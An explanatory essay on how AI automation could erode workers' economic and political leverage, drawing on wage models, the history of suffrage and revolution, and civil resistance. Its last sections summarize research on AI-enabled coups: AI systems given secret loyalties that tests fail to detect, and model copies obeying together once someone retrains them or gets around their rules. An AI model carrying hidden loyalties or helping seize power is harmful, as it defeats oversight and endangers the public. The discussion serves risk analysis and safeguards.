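A law can require a person even where a machine could do the job. For example, American airlines must have at least two pilots on each flight, however good the autopilot is. Such a law makes the cost of the machine, c, effectively infinite in the wage formula.

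A law that requires humans to do a job protects the job but not necessarily the pay. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own gasoline since 1949. Its gas station attendants are not well paid, because many people can do the job and stations can easily replace any one of them.

The number of jobs the law preserves also depends on how much work it requires. Requiring a doctor to examine every patient preserves many doctors' jobs, but requiring only a signature on what AI recommends would preserve very few, because one doctor could approve hundreds of prescriptions a day.

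Legally reserved work is weakest as leverage against the government, because the government can change the law. If people strike in a job that machines can already do, the legislature only needs to pass a bill letting machines do it. Oregon had a ban on self-service gas like New Jersey's and lifted most of it in 2023.

### A few indispensable trades

In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 people, AI does almost everything, but 20 technicians keep the electricity running in its data centers, and nobody else can do their job. Nearly all output would stop if the technicians went on strike, but it would hardly change if the other 980 people stopped working.

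The AI's owners could pay each of the 20 technicians 10 units, for a total of 200. Giving all 1,000 people half a unit each would cost 500. Satisfying the technicians is therefore cheaper, and once they are satisfied, nobody else has much to threaten the owners with.

The technicians could strike on everyone's behalf, but they would risk losing very good pay. In some countries they would also be breaking the law. Since 1947, American law has barred unions from most strikes meant to put pressure on a different employer, and Britain removed legal protection from such strikes in 1990. Sweden allows them, and its dockworkers, electricians and postal workers have used them to support striking mechanics at Tesla.

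More people gain leverage if they can enter the trades that have it. In the economy with an elasticity of 0.5, if office workers stay out of physical work, they earn nothing and the physical workers earn 1.65 in total. If the office workers move into physical work, the two groups together earn 2.78, and all of them can join a strike that would stop the economy. But the original physical workers lose about a sixth of their pay, which gives them a reason to favor strict licensing and long apprenticeships.

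Open entry also works only in occupations with enough jobs for the people who enter. An economy could employ many more builders and carers than it does now. But if it trained the other 980 people as data-center technicians when there were only 20 such jobs, each technician would become easy to replace, and most of the 980 would still have no work to withhold.

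## When AI can do all work

The data-center technicians could stop the economy because no machine could do their job. If AI could do every job, even a well-organized group would lose this leverage. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what people would then earn and how much output would still depend on them.

The model assumes that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all economically valuable work if given enough computing power, or compute. AGI makes automating a job possible but not always worthwhile. A perfect AI therapist, for example, might use so much compute that a human one is cheaper. The model also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, Restrepo counts the energy that machines use as part of compute.

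### Why AI takes over all essential work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if continued growth depends on it. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, delivery, policing and defense. He calls all other work supplementary, because the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges, though the boundary depends on what people want in the future.

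Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. This seems to conflict with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two countries gain from trade when each specializes in what it does relatively best. By the same reasoning, AI might do only some bottleneck tasks, and people would do the rest.

Suppose an economy has two essential tasks, planning and building, and output is the square root of the product of their amounts. The whole workforce can do one unit of either task. AI needs 1 unit of compute for a unit of planning and 10 for a unit of building. With 90 units of compute, if AI does all the planning and people do all the building, output is √(90 × 1), or about 9.5. But with that much planning, more of it adds little. If 40 units of compute are shifted to building, AI adds 4 units of building to the workforce's 1, and output rises to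 √(50 × 5), or about 15.8.

People still specialize in building, as comparative advantage predicts, but AI does four-fifths of it. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's principle requires only one of two countries to specialize. The other makes both goods if it has enough resources.

### How output becomes a sum

Once AI takes part in all bottleneck work, output approaches

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s)H(s)) + N

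Y is output, Q is the total amount of compute, and A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. H(s) is the number of people who have skill s. CEU(s), short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute that AI would need to replace one of those people in the most compute-intensive task they can do. Σ means adding up CEU(s)H(s) over all skills for which AI also does that task. N is the output of the remaining people, whose most compute-intensive task is supplementary work that AI leaves to them.

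Suppose AI needs α units of compute to do one person's work. If the person does the work instead, those units are free for other uses, where each adds A to output, so the person adds αA. Someone with skill s adds most in the task where α is highest. That highest α is CEU(s), so they add A × CEU(s). If employers compete for workers, the wage equals this amount, which is also the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. That cost corresponds to the machine's cost, c, in the bargaining formula.

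People who do only supplementary work earn less than it would cost to automate that work. If their wages rose to that cost, employers would start to automate it too. People keep the work because enough of them are willing to do it for less.

In the planning and building economy, A is about 0.158 and replacing the whole workforce takes 10 units of compute, so total wages end up at 1.58. In the table, AI can do both tasks from the start and only compute grows.

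| Compute (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labor share | Withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.58 | 50% | 50% |
| 90 | 15.81 | 1.58 | 10% | 10% |
| 990 | 158.11 | 1.58 | 1% | 1% |

Total wages more than triple and then stop rising, while output keeps growing. Restrepo proves more generally that total wages are at least as high as before AGI and that labor's share of income tends to zero.

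### What a general strike would cost

A general strike would reduce output to zero if only people could build, even though workers received half of all income. In the additive economy, a general strike removes only what workers contribute, so output falls to AQ. Workers are paid exactly what they contribute, so the withdrawal loss equals the labor share, and both shrink together.

The owners of compute lose even less. In the example, once there are at least 10 units of compute, they earn AQ whether or not anyone else works, so a general strike doesn't reduce their income. With 1 unit, a strike would cut their income from 0.50 to 0.16.

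Small groups of workers also lose their special leverage. In Restrepo's economy, a walkout by the airport refuelers would cost only about as much as their pay.

A sudden walkout could still do more damage until the owners moved compute to the strikers' work. Over longer periods, the model implies Restrepo's conclusion that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world.

### How much compute it would take

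The speed of this decline depends on how much compute AI needs to replace a person. In Restrepo's model, the labor share can't exceed

human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute is the number of workers times the compute needed to replace one. Restrepo estimates the world's machine compute at 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸.

A current estimate of machine compute is about 40 times higher. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026 was equivalent to 20.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100 a rating equivalent to about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple (8-bit) operations per second, for a total of about 4 × 10²². According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, global capacity is doubling every seven months.

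The table shows the human share of total compute for 4 billion workers, and how many doublings from the March 2026 level would reduce that share to 50% and to 1%.

| Operations per second to replace one worker | Human part, machines at 10²¹ | Human part, machines at 4 × 10²² | Doublings until 50% | Doublings until 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 17 | 23 |
| 10¹⁶ | 99.998% | 99.9% | 10 | 17 |
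| 10¹³ | 98% | 50% | 0 | 7 |
| 10¹¹ | 29% | 1% | already passed | 0 |

At the current pace, 7 doublings take about four years and 17 take about ten. These percentages would apply only if AGI existed. AI still can't do some work, however much compute it has, so the 1% in the bottom row is not an estimate of workers' leverage today.

Which row applies depends on the work. Bara cites 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations per second for language models doing reasoning tasks, and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for physical tasks such as handling objects. CEU is based on the most compute-intensive task a person can do, so an accountant who can also lay bricks belongs in one of the upper rows. Their ability to lay bricks would probably be worth more in this economy than their accounting qualification.

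Errors in the machine total matter much less than this choice of row. Epoch AI estimated that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, and chips rarely run at their rated speed. But a factor-of-two error shifts the dates by only seven months, while going from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁶ shifts them by almost ten years.

Compute may not keep doubling for that long, because it needs electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State. The record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record power capacity every ten. If the same ratio held worldwide, ten more doublings of compute would multiply AI's power use by about 128, to roughly what the whole world now generates. If replacing a worker takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, the human part would still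 be about half then. Restrepo's second premise could therefore fail before workers lost most of their leverage, unless chips became much more efficient or energy much more plentiful.

### A gradual or a sudden loss

Restrepo describes two extreme paths to the AGI economy. On the gradual path, AI can do a task long before there is enough compute to make automating it worthwhile. Employers automate the least compute-intensive tasks first. Total wages rise throughout, but when employers begin to automate a task, pay for the people doing it falls for a while as compute gets cheaper. These workers gradually move to other tasks they can do, and their pay then rises again until employers begin to automate the next task.

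On the jagged path, compute is plentiful but a necessary algorithm is missing. Employers automate a task as soon as AI can do it. Suppose that in the planning and building economy, AI learns to build only once there are 90 units of compute.

| With 90 units of compute | Output | Total wages | Labor share | Withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before AI can build | 9.49 | 4.74 | 50% | 100% |
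| Just after | 15.81 | 1.58 | 10% | 10% |

Workers lose two-thirds of their pay and nine-tenths of their leverage at once, even though the economy is two-thirds richer. Their pay was high just before the fall because AI had made planning so plentiful that builders were scarce. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that workers' leverage will last. In an economy with many skills, some workers would be earning these high wages while others had already lost theirs, so inequality could rise sharply during the transition.

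Restrepo thinks the actual path could combine the jagged and gradual paths. The jagged path looks more likely for cognitive work. If replacing a worker takes 10¹³ operations per second, the chips that existed in March 2026 had enough computing power to replace 4 billion workers, so the constraint is mainly AI's ability to do the work. Physical work may follow a more gradual path if it takes at least a thousand times as much compute.

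### Higher wages than in which economy?

Restrepo uses a thought experiment to show that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If a representative 1% of the workforce moved to a "no-AGI zone" and worked exactly as people did before AGI, they would produce what 1% of the workforce used to earn. The rest of the economy would lose output equal to their current wages. This move can't raise total output, because a competitive economy already uses people and compute in the way that produces the most. The 1% must therefore earn at least as much now as they would produce in the zone. The proof covers only total wages, so wages for particular skills can still fall.

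But the economy "before AGI" in this proof has no compute. In the example, total wages in that economy are 0.50. Workers on the jagged path whose wages fall from 4.74 to 1.58 still earn more than that, so their loss doesn't contradict Restrepo's result. Today's wages already benefit from a great deal of machinery, and the proof doesn't guarantee they will stay this high.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how far wages could fall when machines are plentiful from the start. Automation moves from simple tasks to complex ones, and a machine, meaning one unit of capital, does an automated task as well as a worker. While many tasks still need people, labor is scarce and a worker earns more than a machine. Once the automated fraction of tasks passes K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labor, there are too few human tasks to keep all workers busy. Some workers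 then have to do automated tasks alongside machines, and output becomes A(K + L), where A is now the output of one unit of either capital or labor. From then on, a worker earns only as much as a machine.

With ten units of capital per worker, wages collapse before AI can do everything, by the time machines can do 91% of tasks. If the tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, wages rise until about 83% of tasks are automated and then fall by about 85%.

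Korinek and Suh simulate several speeds of automation. If employers automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow roughly in line with output indefinitely. If AI can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. With the paper's parameter values, the wage ends about 64% below where it started, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do. Wages collapse, but start to recover in about the ninth year, once investors have built enough machines to make labor scarce again.

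The final wage of 0.50 is also what workers in this model would earn with no machines. So the model is consistent with Restrepo's proof, even though wages fall by almost two-thirds from a starting point that resembles today's economy.

The proof fails if production needs another scarce input, such as land, because the no-AGI zone would then have to outbid AI companies for it. Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource shows the effect on wages when workers are already interchangeable with machines. If the resource's owners receive 10% of income and the combined number of workers and machines grows tenfold with no change in technology, output rises to 7.9 times its original level but the wage falls by 21%. If the owners receive 30%, the wage falls by half.

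Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that AI could eventually push up the price of land until a person's wage no longer buys enough food. Without deriving the numbers from a model, he guesses a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He thinks faster innovation could keep wages up for many years first. Restrepo replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the total of wages and land income would still rise. That would help a farmer who owns land but not a tenant whose rent goes up.

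Innovation can also raise wages without restoring workers' bargaining power. In Restrepo's model, when AI also does science, better technology multiplies the output of both people and compute. Technology then grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 10% a year and β is 2, wages grow by about 5% a year and output by about 15%. Workers get richer, but their share of income and the share of output that would be lost if they went on strike both shrink by nearly a tenth each year.

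People may have income other than wages. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) describes a future in which wages collapse but most people become much better off, partly because they earn income from investments.

### Competitive pay and secure property

Restrepo assumes that employers compete until each worker earns the full A × CEU. This may be optimistic, since Epoch AI found that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a few companies also did most of the hiring, workers would have to bargain for their pay. A worker with no outside option who got half the surplus would earn half of A × CEU. The owners would then lose the other half in a strike. But the fraction of output at risk would shrink as compute grew, so weak competition would reduce pay without giving workers lasting leverage.

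Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that comparative advantage is compatible with pay of one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage if companies can cheaply run another copy of an AI. At such low pay, the trouble of employing a person may exceed what the person adds. People work far more slowly than AI systems and might not understand how those systems communicate. Employers might then hire nobody, just as they don't hire five-year-olds today. Restrepo's model leaves out these difficulties, so its workers always find some job.

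Kulveit also doubts that economists can treat AI simply as capital that people own. AI systems might come to own property and spend money on their own goals, and then not all the income from compute would go to people. Even where people own the compute, their property may be only an entry in a database run by a state or a company, and it is secure only as long as someone with enough power enforces it.

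These objections don't undermine the prediction that the labor share will fall, and Kulveit offers no alternative model of wages. They matter more for the hope that people can live well on the income from compute. Restrepo suggests sharing that income through a universal payment or by treating compute as a public resource. Either would require a government to keep paying people who could no longer pressure it by refusing to work.

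## Why governments have shared power with people they needed

During the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the small elites that ruled most Western countries extended the vote to poorer people, who used it to tax the elites. One explanation is that the elites feared revolution and needed the people who might revolt as workers and soldiers. AI could weaken both reasons, because machines can take over some of the work and may also make a revolt easier to put down.

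### Why elites gave votes instead of money

An elite that fears a revolt would rather pay people than give them votes, because it can stop paying once the danger has passed. People who expect this have little reason to accept the money. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to trust because whoever made it will later be free to break it. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites extended the franchise, the right to vote, to solve this problem. The power to threaten a government rarely lasts, because crowds go home and organizers tire. A vote lets people keep some of that power after the unrest ends.

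Suppose poor citizens earn 40 a year each, and the elite could afford to give each of them another 20. A revolution would leave them with 50 a year because of the damage it would do. Democracy would give them 60, because they would vote for the extra 20 every year. If unrest seriously threatens the elite in only one year out of ten, the elite will pay the 20 only in those years. If citizens value next year's income 5% less than this year's, their income with these occasional payments is worth about as much to them as a steady 43 a year, so they would rather revolt. The elite can stop them only by extending the vote. If the threat came back in eight years out of ten, their income with the payments would be worth about 56 a year, and they would accept the elite's offer.

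So a labor movement that can frequently threaten the elite may get money instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century but became a full democracy only in 1919. Britain and France had weaker labor movements and extended the vote earlier.

The two repaired the proof in the 2000 article in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). The version in Acemoglu's lecture *Institutional Change and Democratization* (2019) includes an intermediate case. If people expect to get the vote the next time unrest breaks out, they may accept money this time, which tempts the elite to delay. The elite then extends the vote only some of the time, and revolutions sometimes happen.

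The British reforms fit the basic story well. Years of riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The act raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. In 1867, during a sharp economic downturn and a year after riots in London's Hyde Park, Parliament raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Redistribution followed. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, partly because of the First World War.

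People who expect AI to take their leverage away can still strike and protest now, but they may not be able to in twenty years. A promise of future payments is therefore worth little to them unless it comes with rights or property that are hard to take back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their original model that an elite can't take back the vote, but that may not hold once people have lost their economic leverage.

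### When a revolt is worth the risk

*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) reduces the decision to revolt to two numbers. The elite receives a share θ of all income, and a revolution would destroy a share μ. Citizens have 1 − θ to divide among themselves now, and would have 1 − μ after a revolution. They gain from revolting if

θ > μ

In this model a revolt always succeeds. If it succeeds only with probability q, and rebels who fail lose everything, the condition becomes

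q(1 − μ) > 1 − θ

(The 2000 article uses the same letters differently: μ is the share that survives a revolution, and q is the chance that a threat arises.)

AI could lower both sides of this condition, with opposite effects on the incentive to revolt. If labor's share of income falls, 1 − θ falls and people have less to lose. If automated policing, surveillance and weapons make revolts more likely to fail, q falls. The table shows one case of each.

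| Situation | Elite's share (θ) | Share destroyed (μ) | Chance of success (q) | Expected share after a revolt | Share without one | Revolt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40% | 30% | 80% | 56% | 60% | No |
| Labor's share falls | 60% | 30% | 80% | 56% | 40% | Yes |
| Policing also improves | 60% | 30% | 50% | 35% | 40% | No |

With μ at 30% and θ at 60%, a revolt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 57%. That threshold falls to 14% at θ = 90% and to 1.4% at θ = 99%. So if AI's owners received nearly all income, they would have to make revolt almost hopeless to remove the motive for it.

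The formula exaggerates this motive because it counts only shares of income. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the citizens' share falls from 60% to 10%. Their income rises from 0.6 to 1.0 times the original economy's total income, and they live much better. The formula implies that they would risk all of it for a 15% chance of winning, but few comfortable people would. Workers also own homes and pensions and receive benefits, so the elite's share of income may rise by less than labor's share falls.

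Punishment matters as much as the chance of success. If failed rebels went back to their old incomes, q would drop out of the condition and people would gain from revolting whenever θ was above μ, however small their chances. Surveillance deters people partly because it lets a government find out afterward who took part. Unemployment, however, makes people more willing to revolt. According to *A Theory of Political Transitions*, also by Acemoglu and Robinson, the threat of revolution is greatest when people give up little by joining, as in a recession. Someone who has lost their job to AI loses no wages by protesting.

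As with a strike, each person has a reason to leave the risk to others. If winning would be worth $10,000 to each of a million citizens, and one more participant raises the chance of winning by one in a million, joining is worth one cent to that person. Joining could also get them fired or imprisoned. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?*, criticizes Acemoglu and Robinson for setting this problem aside and inferring what a group will do from what would benefit it. Their 2006 book discusses ways around the problem, such as the Viet Minh's practice of giving land only to Vietnamese peasants who cooperated. But the main model assumes that citizens have solved the problem, so it is better at explaining why people might want to revolt than at predicting when they will.

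### When repression pays

An elite can also use force, and whether it does depends on how much force would cost compared with democracy. Suppose democracy would cost the elite 25% of its income in taxes. Landowners who would lose 10% of their income by putting down an uprising will send troops, while factory owners who would lose 35% will prefer to give people the vote.

The 2006 book uses this comparison to explain why industrial societies are more likely to become democratic than agricultural ones. Fighting disrupts factories more than fields because factories depend on skilled people and on complicated dealings with suppliers and customers. The explanation depends on this difference, because if force did the same damage to land and capital, the amount of capital in the economy would not affect whether the elite represses.

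An economy run by AI would have an enormous amount of capital, but some of it, like land, might stay productive during unrest. A factory without workers can keep running while police clear the streets outside. But data centers and power lines are vulnerable to sabotage, so AI's owners might still lose a lot in a long conflict.

A falling labor share could also make the elite more willing to use force. In Acemoglu's lecture, greater inequality makes voters want higher taxes, which makes democracy more expensive for the rich. Democracy therefore emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality. When inequality is low, people don't threaten to revolt, and when it is very high, the elite would rather use force than accept democracy. AI could raise inequality beyond the level at which revolt becomes attractive, to one at which the elite prefers repression.

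### Evidence that the threat of revolution mattered

The threat of revolution is hard to measure, because a government that gives in early may never face an uprising. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) studies European countries from 1820 to 1938 and measures the threat each faced by looking at revolutions in other countries. An uprising in Paris could encourage radicals in Brussels and frighten the Belgian government, whatever was happening in Belgium.

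Each additional revolutionary event in Europe was associated with a 2-percentage-point increase in the share of men who could vote in neighboring countries. It also raised the odds of a major suffrage reform by 75%. For a country with a 4% chance of reform in a given year, that would raise the chance to about 7%.

Aidt and Jensen control for income, education, war, inequality and other possible causes. They calculate that unmeasured factors could explain away the main result only if those factors mattered 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones. This is good evidence that revolutions abroad led to reform, but weaker evidence that fear was the reason, because revolutions also spread ideas that may have persuaded some members of the elite.

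Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* quotes a different objection from the economist Roger Congleton. He argues that governments almost always adopted reforms through existing constitutional procedures, that many reforms did not follow a large revolt, and that many large demonstrations had no obvious effect. The first two points are compatible with the theory, since a government that acts early can follow its own rules and avoid a revolt. The failed demonstrations are a bigger problem for the theory unless there is some way to tell in advance which ones a government will take seriously.

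In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) collected data on who took part in opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. Movements led mainly by industrial workers or the urban middle classes brought democracy more often than other movements. The link was stronger in urban societies and in more recent decades. It held up well for industrial workers when the study allowed for other explanations, but the evidence for the middle classes was mixed.

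Dahlum and colleagues argue that these groups had the motive and the capacity to bring about democracy. Industrial workers' capacity presumably included the ability to stop production, which AI would reduce. These workers also had unions, meeting places and experience of acting together. Those could outlast the jobs for a while, but a union with no workplaces to organize would struggle to recruit a new generation.

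### Other reasons for extending the vote

Historians and economists have several other explanations for democratization, and some of these involve motives for sharing power that don't depend on needing anyone's work.

Parties within the elite may have extended the vote to win elections. In Britain, the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli opposed a Liberal reform bill in 1866 and then passed a more radical one in 1867. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that he was looking for votes, because the reform increased the electorate by 145% in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where they were strong. The Conservatives lost the election the next year. More plausibly, both parties thought reform was inevitable and each wanted to write the rules.

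Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed in 2004 that part of the elite wanted more voters because this would change how politicians spent public money. With a small electorate, politicians could win by handing out favors. A larger one pushed them to spend on things that benefited everyone, such as clean water, and much of the elite wanted those too. Oded Galor and Omer Moav suggest that owners of capital wanted an educated workforce, and that wider voting rights helped produce one.

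Some reforms came from the middle class. *Protest and Social Movements in Modern History (ca. 1800–1900)* describes the French campaign for wider suffrage that led to the revolution of 1848 as firmly middle-class. Acemoglu and Robinson argue, however, that most middle-class republicans did not want all men to vote and gave way only under pressure from workers in the streets of Paris. Both accounts can be true, because the people who start a campaign often don't control its outcome.

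Ideas also mattered. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values were probably the main reason British women got the vote, since their campaign did not seriously threaten revolution. They think values explain less about why poor men got the vote, because Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before Germany and Sweden became democratic. *Intellectuals and Democratization, 1905–1912 and 1989–1996* (Kurzman and Leahey, 2004) gives educated people a larger role. It finds that countries with a higher proportion of university-educated adults moved further toward democracy in 1989–1996.

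These accounts have different implications if AI does most work. The desire for an educated workforce would disappear. Rivalry within the elite could remain a reason to share power, because a losing faction might still want public support. Values could also last, though people might hold them less firmly if they were expensive to act on. The threat of revolution fits the European evidence best, but it was probably not the only cause, so its loss would not remove every reason to share power.

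### Mass armies and the vote

Governments have also needed people to fight. In the 1800s, railways made it possible to move and supply huge armies, and European states came to rely on ordinary men to fill them. Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argued in 2008 that this created another commitment problem, because conscripts fight hard only if they gain from winning. An elite can promise them a share of the country's income but break that promise after the war, so it may have to give them the vote instead.

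Swedish campaigners expressed the same idea in the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote", which Stasavage discusses in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020). Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and extended the vote to most men in 1909. During the Vietnam War, the argument that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote helped persuade the United States to lower its voting age from 21 to 18.

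The timing fits less well elsewhere. Prussia conscripted men from 1814 but kept a voting system that heavily favored the rich until 1918. Britain passed its three major nineteenth-century reform acts without conscription. Aidt and Jensen find some evidence that war led to suffrage reform, but war can lead to reform in several ways. Germany became a democracy in 1918 and 1919 after its army had lost the war and some of its units had revolted, so the old elite was giving way to soldiers who had stopped obeying.

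The evidence is clearer for taxes. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in 2010 that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased their top income tax rates much more than countries that didn't. This suggests that governments make concessions when they need people to fight, though the concession isn't always the vote.

Armies began to need fewer people well before modern AI. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and concluded that precise long-range weapons had made mass armies less useful by the late twentieth century. Many countries ended conscription, and none of them took away the vote as a result. So a right that people win because a government needs them can outlast that need, at least while the government still needs them in other ways.

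### People who refuse orders

A government needs people even to put down a revolt. Soldiers have to fire, police have to make arrests, and officials have to keep paying both. If enough of them refuse, the government loses, however many weapons it owns.

In March 1920, soldiers who wanted to overthrow Germany's new democracy seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior civil servants would not work for Kapp, the central bank would not hand over money, and millions of workers went on strike. The coup collapsed within days. But refusal had also helped the coup at the start. The army's leaders would not fight the rebels, so the elected government had to flee.

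Refusal also has to spread to be effective. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian declined to lead troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The government replaced him and later imprisoned him, and the same army helped clear the city. In South Korea in December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of them held back, and one commander testified that he had ignored an order to drag lawmakers out. Parliament voted down the decree that night.

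Soldiers are more likely to refuse orders when they face large crowds, partly because they may have friends and relatives among the protesters. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns drew more people, and security forces were more likely to change sides when they faced one. But governments differ in ways that affect which kind of campaign arises, so the gap doesn't show that every violent movement would have done better without violence.

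Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that their success rate had fallen from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% after 2010. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7% of the population to 1.3% over the same period. Chenoweth also pointed to governments that had learned to divide and outlast their opponents, and to movements that relied more on street demonstrations than on strikes. Most of this happened before AI could do much policing, so AI is not the main cause. But the decline suggests that protest is weaker when people don't also strike, and AI could leave them in that position.

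### How far AI can replace soldiers and officials

AI can weaken this check on governments without replacing every soldier. A ruler who needs 50,000 soldiers to control a capital has to rely on ordinary people, many of whom will sympathize with the crowd. If machines cut that number to 500, the ruler can choose the most loyal soldiers and pay each ten times as much, with a total payroll one-tenth the size.

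Automation has gone furthest in surveillance. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues finding that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. China has also exported the technology, particularly to autocracies and weak democracies. Cameras and software can replace many of the people who used to watch and inform on others, but police officers still have to make arrests.

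Weapons are changing quickly too. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots. People controlled the machines remotely, and others built, repaired and transported them. Ukraine also remained short of infantry, because it still needed soldiers to hold ground. Robots do badly at the physical work involved in searching buildings, guarding prisoners and policing a city for months.

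Officials may be easier to replace than riot police, because more of their work is cognitive. An official who disapproves of an order can delay it, leak it or ask a court to review it. An AI system that processes tax records or draws up lists of suspects would do none of these things unless someone designed it to. Much of this resistance goes unseen when it succeeds, so a government could remove it in the name of efficiency before anyone noticed.

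Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), arguing that a small group could seize power with AI that surpassed human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks. They describe three main dangers. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that tests failed to detect, and these might pass from one generation of AI to the next. Finally, a few people could have sole access to the most powerful systems.

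The report analyzes how such a coup might happen but doesn't measure how likely it is. The coup would also need AI that governments had trusted with real authority or weapons, or that could take them by force. The people attempting it would need to control enough important systems for long enough to convince everyone else that resistance was pointless, but they would not need robots for every job.

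Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules against using AI for a coup and to build those rules into the systems. They also want military AI to obey the law rather than any one person, outside experts to test it for hidden loyalties, and several groups to have access to the strongest models so that no one group has an advantage. Anthropic adopted a similar idea in its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, asking Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed.

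An AI system that reliably refused unlawful orders could be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. However, copies of a model tend to behave the same way. If someone retrained the model or found a way around its rules, all the copies might obey at once, whereas soldiers rarely all change their minds together. A government could also switch to a model without such rules.

Keeping people in these jobs is a simpler safeguard. A law could require a human officer to approve any use of force against civilians, or require several officials from different institutions to authorize the domestic use of military AI. The number of people matters more than whether there is a "human in the loop", because if one officer approves a thousand drone strikes a day, a ruler has to win over only that officer. Keeping people in military roles will put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals have replaced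 theirs with faster machines. It may be easier to keep people in the police, who don't have to compete with a foreign army.

### An elite that no longer needs the rest

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, argues that throughout history the rich and powerful have depended on other people to produce, invent and fight. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow food and a steward to manage the estate. This mutual dependence gave elites a reason to pay for public schools and health care and to accept democratic government. If AI and robots replaced human labor, elites would lose that reason, because a country's wealth and military strength would no longer depend on the size, health or skill of its population.

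Carvalho expects shared identity to weaken as well. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars, pays taxes and employs cooks and gardeners. With advanced robots, the family could use the factory to make machines that grow its food, build its houses and guard its land. The family would then have few dealings with outsiders and little taxable income. In the worst case, the elite would live in isolated luxury and leave everyone else to poverty or death.

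Carvalho calls this a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to deserve attention. For it to happen, machines would have to replace nearly all physical and cognitive work, and a narrow group would have to control them, be able to defeat any revolt, and be willing to let everyone else suffer. If each of these four conditions had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the calculation shows how the outcome can be unlikely and still far too likely to ignore.

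The last step is the weakest, because lacking an economic reason to support people doesn't give the elite a reason to abandon them. In the planning and building economy with 990 units of compute, giving the whole workforce what it earned before AI would take about 0.3% of output. The elite might pay that out of mild generosity or a small remaining fear of unrest. It could still decide how much to pay and when to stop, so people could live comfortably with no assurance that the payments would continue.

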